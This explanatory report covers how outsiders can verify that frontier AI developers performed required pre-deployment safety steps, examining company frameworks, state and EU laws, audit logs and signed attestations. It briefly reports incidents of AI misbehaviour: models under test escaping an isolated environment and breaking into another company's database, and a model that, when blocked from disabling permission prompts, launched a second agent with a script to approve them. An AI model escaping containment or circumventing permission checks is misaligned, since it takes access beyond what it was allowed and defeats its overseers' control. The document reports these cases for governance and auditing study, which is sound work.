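# Verifying that required safety steps were carried out before an AI model is deployed

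## What it means to verify a safety step

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, commit to taking safety steps before they use or release a new one. They test what the model can do, test the protections around it, write up the risks and get someone senior to approve the result. Many developers publish these commitments in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides on release. Laws in a few places now require some of the same steps. A required step is any action that a developer must complete under such a policy or law before using a model internally or releasing it.

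Verifying a required step means establishing, from evidence that other people can examine, that the developer carried it out. This is difficult because most of the evidence is inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the staff who implement a framework know far more about what happened than customers or governments do, and also more than their own board and senior management. A company's directors may therefore need verification as much as a regulator does.

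### From training to release

A developer saves copies of a model during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A model the public knows by one name is therefore a series of related files. The training team also makes variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which testers use to see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

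A developer's staff often start using a promising snapshot of a model well before anyone outside does, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic describes its process in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a system card being the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. The company used to allow internal use as soon as tests during training suggested a snapshot was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before internal use. Internal use began on February 24, and the system card came out six weeks later, on April 7.

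Internal use deserves its own checks because models can cause harm during it. The July 2026 Transformer news article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes models under test at OpenAI that escaped an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools. The public had no access to those versions of the models.

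Capability evaluation overlaps with all of this. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Specialist teams inside the company run most evaluations, with some help from outside testers. Much of the work is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full ability. For the automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge, Anthropic's testers gave Mythos Preview various tools, rewrote their prompts after studying failures and reported the highest score that any snapshot of the model reached. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff compare results with "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They also set alert thresholds, which are meant to warn them that a model might reach one of those levels before the next full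 assessment.

If a model looks dangerous without protection, engineers build safeguards and testers attack them. OpenAI did this for its model Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws with little human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Google, staff then estimate the residual risk, which is the danger left with safeguards in place. For a model at a critical capability level, they add a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting.

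The company then writes up this work. Anthropic publishes a system card for each major release and a periodic Risk Report covering all its models. Its subject experts record their findings, colleagues comment, and the material goes to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how the new model changes the overall risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. After approval, the company releases the model either widely or, as with Mythos Preview, to a small number of partners.

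Models do not move through these stages in a fixed order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it tightened isolation and monitoring, and it held back one large training run until August 28.

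Developers can also legitimately skip some steps. Google allows staff to skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, for example to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not advance the frontier of capability. The person checking can therefore learn little from a missing record without knowing which steps that model needed.

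### Three claims that people confuse

When a developer announces that it evaluated a model, a listener can conclude that the evaluation took place, that the team did it well, or that the model is safe. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is a good example because the company published an unusually frank account of it. According to that account, the review did take place. Anthropic restricted the model to a small testing group while staff from three teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent goals at odds with the company's and recommended going ahead. Research leaders read the recommendation before lifting the restriction.

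Verifying that the team carried out the exercise does not show that the team did it well. Anthropic concluded afterwards that the exercise had not tested the model hard enough in long-running tasks, which worried it most. The automated testing tool imitated very long sessions poorly, and some of the worst behaviours were too rare to turn up in a modest sample. A small testing group could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and a one-day limit led testers to focus on blatant failures.

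The version that passed the review was also less safe than "passed" might suggest. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and says the review caught none of the most concerning behaviours. In one of the rarer cases its monitoring detected, the model was blocked from turning off permission prompts, then started a second agent and wrote a script to press the approval key for it. Anthropic still thinks the risk was manageable and plans to repeat the review for future models, but it admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

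A complete and honest record of that review would have shown only whether it happened. To judge its quality, someone would need to see the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and have enough expertise to notice what was missing. The model's safety also depends on other factors, including what users and attackers later do with it. A model that nobody tested may turn out to be harmless, but the developer will still have skipped a required step.

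### Compliance and adequacy

Outside reviewers make a similar distinction. A compliance review examines whether a company did what its framework says, while an adequacy review examines whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. Homewood and colleagues distinguish the two, as does Google, which reviews each year whether its own framework is appropriate and whether the company followed it.

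Suppose a framework requires "a test of safeguards" without specifying the test. An engineer types ten hostile prompts and files a note that the model refused them all. A compliance review would pass this, but an adequacy review should not pass the framework, because ten prompts are very weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. Conversely, a company could publish an excellent framework and ignore it.

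Compliance reviews mostly check whether a step took place. They assess the quality of the work only where the company's framework sets a standard for it, which gives the company some reason to write its framework loosely. Laws can have the same limit. Transformer reports that the audits Illinois will require from 2028 will check whether companies follow their safety plans, but not whether the plans are good.

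Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors both to check a company's claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The paper describes the top two levels as unachievable at present. If that is right, even the modest finding that a step took place rests partly on trust in the developer.

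They also warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. A test record is of limited use unless it identifies exactly which version of the system the testers examined.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

This problem of identity comes up in ordinary, well-run testing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's uplift trials and expert red-teaming (in which specialists probed the model for dangerous knowledge) took too long to run on the final version, so the company ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It disclosed this and argued from automated tests that the two versions had comparable abilities in the relevant areas. That may well be right, but a log entry reading "Mythos Preview: red-teaming complete" would have hidden the substitution.

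A digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, solves the naming problem. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching digest. If the digest in a test record matches the digest of the released model, the testers and the public have the same file. If not, the files differ, but nobody can tell from the digests whether the difference matters.

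A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the text to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that text. If anyone changes the text afterwards, the check fails.

Together, these make an attestation, a signed statement that a named step was performed on an item identified by its digest. An evaluation team might sign a statement that it completed a capability evaluation on the model with digest 7c1e… on March 3. Forging or altering that statement without the key is very hard, but an engineer who never ran the test can easily sign a statement that it passed, and the signature will be valid. An attestation establishes that the holder of a particular key made a particular claim about a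 particular file, which at least gives an investigator a definite claim to test and probably a person to question.

### A worked example: the missing test

The developer of a fictional model called Larch has a framework that requires (A) a capability evaluation and (B) a safeguard test, in either order. Once both are complete, the developer (C) writes a risk report, an executive (D) signs off, and the developer (R) releases the model. The five steps can occur in 120 orders, but only two satisfy the framework: A, B, C, D, R and B, A, C, D, R. The company's audit log, its time-ordered record of who did what to which item, contains the following entries:

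| Date | Who acted | Step | Model digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Evaluation team | A: capability evaluation | 7c1e… |
| March 9 | Risk team | C: risk report | 7c1e… |
| March 10 | Chief safety officer | D: sign-off | 7c1e… |
| March 11 | Release engineer | R: release | 7c1e… |

The log has no entry for B. Every entry it does have may be true, with a valid signature and the right digest, so someone who checks only those entries will find nothing wrong. They can find the gap by comparing the log with a list of required steps from another source.

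If the log has no record of a safeguard test, the team may still have run the test and forgotten to log it, or logged it under another name. An authorised person may also have granted a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed without a required step, with a reason and an expiry date. The risk report is a sensible place to look next. If it quotes results from a safeguard test, an investigator can ask for their source. If it does not mention safeguards, the chief safety officer approved an incomplete report.

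Suppose the developer really did skip the test. There are several likely reasons, and the log looks the same under each of them.

The Larch team may have known the test was due and released the model anyway because of a deadline. If so, a reminder would not have helped, but a release gate might have, because it blocks a model from moving to its next stage until the required evidence is present and valid. Homewood and colleagues mention pressure to release untested models, and think publishing the results of compliance reviews could reduce it.

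Or the team may have believed that the test did not apply, perhaps because Larch was an update to an older model whose safeguards had already passed. Google's staff make a similar judgement when they decide whether a new version has "meaningful new capabilities" and so might need a fresh assessment, and two careful people could disagree about it. The remedy is to word the requirement more clearly and to have a rule about who settles doubtful cases.

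Another possibility is simple oversight, in which two teams each assumed the other had run the test. Anthropic says that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. It does not say that anyone skipped a step, but careful organisations do miss things. Automatically comparing the log with the list of required steps before release would catch a lapse like the one at Larch with little effort.

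Safety steps are hardest to verify when someone conceals what happened. Someone may have run a test, disliked the result and deleted the log entry, or may have persuaded colleagues not to begin a test that was likely to go badly. A company's private log is poor evidence against the people who control it, so outsiders would need a log in which they can detect deletions. For a test that never began, they would need witnesses. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they had not shared with upper management, but they also list self-censorship among the obstacles reviewers face.

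## The policies and laws that make steps mandatory

Spotting the gap in Larch's log required knowing which steps the model needed. For a real model, those steps come from the developer's own safety framework, which the developer can rewrite, and from laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Some of these texts require less before a release than they first appear to. Several duties only oblige the company to publish a document, and let the company decide what testing supports it.

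### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each report, the company describes the dangers of its models and the protections around them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Because the reports are not tied to individual releases, there may be no report that cleared a particular model, even if Anthropic has followed the policy.

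A model triggers an extra analysis if Anthropic releases it publicly and judges it significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Internal use also triggers one if the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either because it might pursue goals its developers did not intend or because it automates AI research. For internal use, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of judging that the model could pose such risks, and staff may already have been using the model for some time when it makes that judgement. The next Risk Report must review decisions to use such models internally and consider whether they still look reasonable. This gives outsiders an account of those decisions to examine, but only after they have been made.

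Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each Risk Report and any deployment plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and give at least 200 employees the full text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes notes on unreleased models and a section on the review that precedes internal deployment.

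Outside review of a report is mandatory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions hide so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the overall risk. The Trust can also request a review. Separately, about once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy directs this compliance review away from "substantive outcomes".

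A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, so effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. The July revision added that Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

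This trigger caused some confusion in November 2026. On November 9, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the first statement concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research, so both can be true. But the rule on outside review refers to a model that crosses the threshold, and its wording does not make clear whether a company-wide forecast triggers the rule.

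People with good access to the evidence can also disagree about the facts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a duty begins when a developer reaches a conclusion about its own model, an honest record of that conclusion does not show whether the duty should have begun sooner.

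### The promise that version 3 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from May 2025, contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety and security measures would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer makes this commitment unconditionally.

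Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company will not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Its reason is that the danger to society depends on every frontier developer. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence.

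Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends mostly on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match their precautions, and delay until it has done so. Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, and says it would strongly consider doing so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore slightly overstates the change when it says the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

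This makes the checker's job harder. Under version 2, they could ask whether the promised safeguards were in place before release. Under version 3, they would also need to know what Anthropic believed about its competitors at the time, and most of that information is private or uncertain.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and so made future coordination between labs and governments harder, although he thanks the company for admitting the change in advance. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. AI policy researchers at GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments on paper that it would not follow. They also value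 the Risk Reports, but point out that these still rely largely on self-reporting. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

An honest policy is easier to verify than a pretended one, but a promise that depends on what a competitor does gives outsiders much less to verify.

### OpenAI's two frameworks, and Google's one

OpenAI has one framework for its own use and another to comply with the law. The older one is the Preparedness Framework, whose second version, dated April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, the level below "Critical", needs adequate safeguards before deployment. In August 2026, after models escaped from a test environment, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber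 Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, shows no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out on May 28, 2026. It is the company's official framework under California law and the public summary of its framework for the European Union. Before deployment, a covered model undergoes evaluations with thresholds fixed in advance. A score above the threshold indicates that the model may have reached a new risk tier. OpenAI then weighs further evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

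An auditor could easily compare the test scores with the preset levels and ask for the written justification. The holistic judgement is harder to check, because two competent teams could place a model in different tiers based on the same scores. OpenAI also describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring after release, so a missing pre-release test in that area would not necessarily be a lapse. The framework covers internal use only when a model might circumvent the mechanisms that oversee it.

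OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. An investigator would therefore need to find out which document contains a given promise before asking what the consequences of breaking it are.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework lets staff skip a fresh assessment, and any safety case that might have followed, if they first judge that a new version has no meaningful new capabilities. The record should include the reasons for that judgement even when no assessment follows.

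### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the company sets danger thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use, uses third parties, and manages risk from its own internal use of models. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

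The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute does not name an executive who must sign, leaving that to the governance arrangements each company describes in its framework.

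The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer group, and a much smaller share for the biggest laboratories.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles the California law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California generally allows 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

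Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checking by requiring independent compliance audits every year, starting in 2028. Auditors will compare a company's conduct with its own safety plan, so the audits will depend heavily on how precisely the plan describes the company's duties.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,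 whichever is higher.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the European market and proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. They must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report with the assessment and their reasons for going ahead, though in limited circumstances they may send the full report shortly after release. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluations, unless the new model is sufficiently similar to one with an established safety record or the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Signatories must keep the main records for ten years. Much of this evidence goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

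A separate part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A frontier model is not itself a high-risk system, but a product built on one may be. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must have a quality management system, with written testing procedures and a statement of who is responsible for what. The provider must also assemble technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the system meets the rules. It must then keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

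High-risk systems must also log events automatically while they operate, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs would help an investigator reconstruct a harmful decision, but they would not normally show whether the developer ran a required test before release, since they cover the system in use. An investigator would look for evidence of testing in the quality management records and the technical documentation.

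Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as machinery. The maximum fine for breaking them will be 3% of turnover or €15 million, with lower limits for small companies.

| Policy or law | Trigger | Main step | Evidence | Sanction |
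|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Three to six months pass, or a model poses significantly more risk | Analyse and publish risks | Risk Report or single-model analysis | None in the policy |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Deployment of a covered model | Evaluate; decide whether risk is acceptable | Scores and written justification | State and EU penalties |
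| Google: Frontier Safety Framework | Meaningful new capabilities | Assess; safety case at a critical level | Assessment and approval | None in the policy |
| California: SB 53 | Large developer; new frontier model | Follow own framework; publish report | Framework and transparency report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developer; serious incident | Follow own framework; report incident | Framework and incident report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
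| EU: general-purpose models | Systemic risk | Evaluate, test and reduce risk | Test records; Model Report under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU: high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Sale or use of a high-risk system | Quality management and conformity assessment | Technical file, declaration and logs | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Doing a step or publishing something about it

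The EU AI Act's rule for frontier models is the clearest example of a legal duty to carry out safety steps. A developer that never does adversarial testing breaks the Act, even if it publishes an excellent account of its approach to that testing.

In California's transparency report, the company must summarise the risk assessments that its framework called for and state how far third parties took part. The statute does not prescribe a particular evaluation or require outside evaluators, so a company could truthfully report that no third party was involved and satisfy that part of the law. However, a separate requirement obliges the company to comply with its framework. If the company wrote that an outside laboratory would test every new model, it has to arrange the test.

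Anthropic's policy contains a similar mixture. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Someone who finds that the company has stopped using the safeguard would therefore need to check whether it disclosed the change, usually in the next Risk Report, before concluding that it broke the policy. Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company explicitly says are not hard commitments. Missing one does not breach the policy if the company reports the failure.

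Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would set rules for risk assessment, testing and auditing, embed evaluators in companies, and limit the pace of development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that government agencies or third-party organisations would carry out the mandatory testing, and that the risk assessments would also cover models in internal use.

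### When a company's own words become law

Most unusually, SB 53 makes a company's failure to follow its own framework a violation of state law. The Attorney General has to show only that the framework required a step and that the company did not take it, not that the step would have made the model safer.

Holding developers legally to their published safety frameworks gives those promises some force, but it also penalises precision. Suppose one developer promises 100 hours of expert attacks on its safeguards before each release, another promises "appropriate safeguard testing", and both stop after 60 hours. The first has broken its framework and may face a penalty, while the second can argue that 60 hours was appropriate. The first developer carries the greater legal risk, even though its promise was more useful and both models received the same testing. A cautious lawyer would presumably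 advise developers to keep their promises vague.

The law requires a framework to cover every listed subject, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules limit the problem, but a company can still write "appropriate" in its framework instead of a specific figure such as 100 hours.

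Companies can also keep ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic leaves SB 53's specific requirements to separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI also has two documents. There can be innocent reasons for this. OpenAI says that one of its documents, the Preparedness Framework, is partly meant to advance the science and may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. But separate documents may also let a company advertise one standard and legally bind itself to a lower one. The ban on misleading statements would catch some abuses, such as falsely claiming to have finished a test, but it would not stop a company from openly lowering a voluntary standard, because doing so misleads no one.

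Some of the vagueness predates SB 53. Anthropic began removing numbers from its policy in October 2024, when it dropped a rule to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and a requirement for a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer. Anthropic (2026) also records that a self-review that year had convinced the company it needed more flexibility. These reasons are respectable and would have applied without any threat of a fine.

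The law also has not stopped companies from making precise promises. Scripps News reported that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. An investigator could check that wait with two reliable timestamps. It is much harder to check whether a model's safety rests on a "strong argument", though that may matter more.

### How the frameworks scored

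In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks would score only 52%. Almost no company stated its risk tolerance in numbers, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

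The researchers graded what the companies had written, so a low score does not mean that a company skipped its tests. A company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The percentages also depend on how the criteria were chosen and weighted, so 35% is not a measure of how safe a company's models are. The study is better evidence of whether the promised steps are adequate than of whether companies carry them out. It still suggests that a reviewer who confirmed every promised step at one of these companies would often have confirmed a rather limited set of steps.

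The criteria also cover outside checks, including whether a company involves external auditors, and the frameworks published since then still give companies considerable discretion over these checks. Anthropic commits to a yearly procedural review, but it must have its risk analysis reviewed only under the capability and redaction conditions. OpenAI draws on external experts "as available and appropriate" when it justifies accepting a risk. That wording makes it hard to show that OpenAI missed a required step if no outside expert took part.

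## Writing checkable requirements when there is no fixed checklist

A fixed checklist would be easier to verify than wording like this, but it may not suit frontier models. Airline pilots run through the same checks before every take-off, and an investigator can usually establish whether they did. One list works for them because they fly the same type of aircraft each day and its makers know most of the ways it can fail. A frontier model is less familiar, even to the people who trained it. Tests that suited the last model may miss what is dangerous about the next, and people disagree about when a model counts as new.

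### Why lists of tests go out of date

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on hard problems for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. If a policy had listed the old evaluations as its requirements, OpenAI could have completed them all and still missed these failures.

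Elicitation has no natural end point either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists an intention to evaluate models without underestimating what they can do, but a team can always do more to meet that aim. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Three teams could honestly report those three figures for the same model, and any of them could also have written better prompts or supplied better tools.

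In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that a document-based certification process that takes years cannot work when developers deploy new models weekly, if not daily. Frontier developers do not release a new flagship every day, but they change their snapshots and safeguards often enough to cause the same problem.

### New models and deployments

A rule that applies to "every new model" needs to define "new model." The strictest definition would count any change to the weights as a new model. A digest detects every such change, but training software updates the weights many thousands of times in a training run, and nobody could do a full evaluation after each update.

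That definition also misses changes that leave the weights alone, such as giving the model a web browser or access to a customer's email, which may make it more dangerous. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes its capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. This rule covers more of the changes that matter, but someone first has to decide whether the risk has increased. OpenAI also commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. A checker can verify that by looking at dates, although a model may change a great deal in six months.

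Definitions based on capability are slightly circular, because staff need some evidence about a model before they know whether they must collect more. Google, for example, asks whether a version has meaningful new capabilities, and Anthropic asks whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. A quick automatic measurement could show when a full evaluation is due.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. They would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard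 to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

The term "deployment" causes similar problems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that it comes in many types and degrees. Under that definition, an engineer who uses a new model to fix the company's own software has deployed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, in which staff train, test and use models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), from internal and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

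The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the research stage, so a rule that applied only "before deployment" would not have covered them. It may be better to base the requirement on what a model can access. People should find it easier to agree on whether a model can run code than on whether a training exercise counts as deployment. After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

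### Anthropic's four shortfalls

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and published a review of how well it had followed the old one. It reported four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the policy. These cases are useful because they actually happened and each tests a different part of what a record can show.

Anthropic completed its most recent evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval that its policy allowed. Anyone could have caught this by comparing two logged dates, provided everyone agreed when the interval began, which the old policy left ambiguous. Anthropic says the delay let its teams improve their elicitation, which made the evaluations better. Its new policy clarifies the definition of the interval and extends it to six months so that teams don't rush. A one-week grace period would have been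 enough to allow the three-day delay. Avoiding rushed elicitation is a good reason for a longer interval, but the extension also gives models twice as long to improve between tests.

The second shortfall concerned autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. The old policy specified placeholder tasks for testing it, and Anthropic replaced them with others that it considered a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, the company should have amended the text first. Keeping the old tasks would have satisfied that reading but, by Anthropic's account, made the test weaker. Anyone checking a log that recorded a digest of the task set could have detected the swap, but not determined whether it was a breach, because that depended on an ambiguous sentence in the policy. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in the new policy and said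 it would try to clarify such points in advance.

Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N prompting (letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best result) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking it to reason step by step). A log entry reading "capability evaluation complete" would have hidden this. A reviewer could have caught it from the log only if the log recorded the settings of each run and the policy listed the techniques to use. Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Its remedy was to start tracking such gaps systematically, which may well work but gives an outsider little to check.

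The last shortfall involved the sixfold scaling buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish that buffer. It relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident predictions. An ordinary log would not have revealed this, because the tests took place and the entries would have looked complete. Someone would have had to read the test design and ask what a pass was supposed to prove. Anthropic changed the policy to acknowledge the difficulty and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

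A simple log therefore works best for catching the shortfall that mattered least. The missing elicitation and the missing buffer both affected whether the tests could detect danger, and finding them required people who understood the tests. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is plausible, but it was assessing itself.

### Changing a rule after missing it

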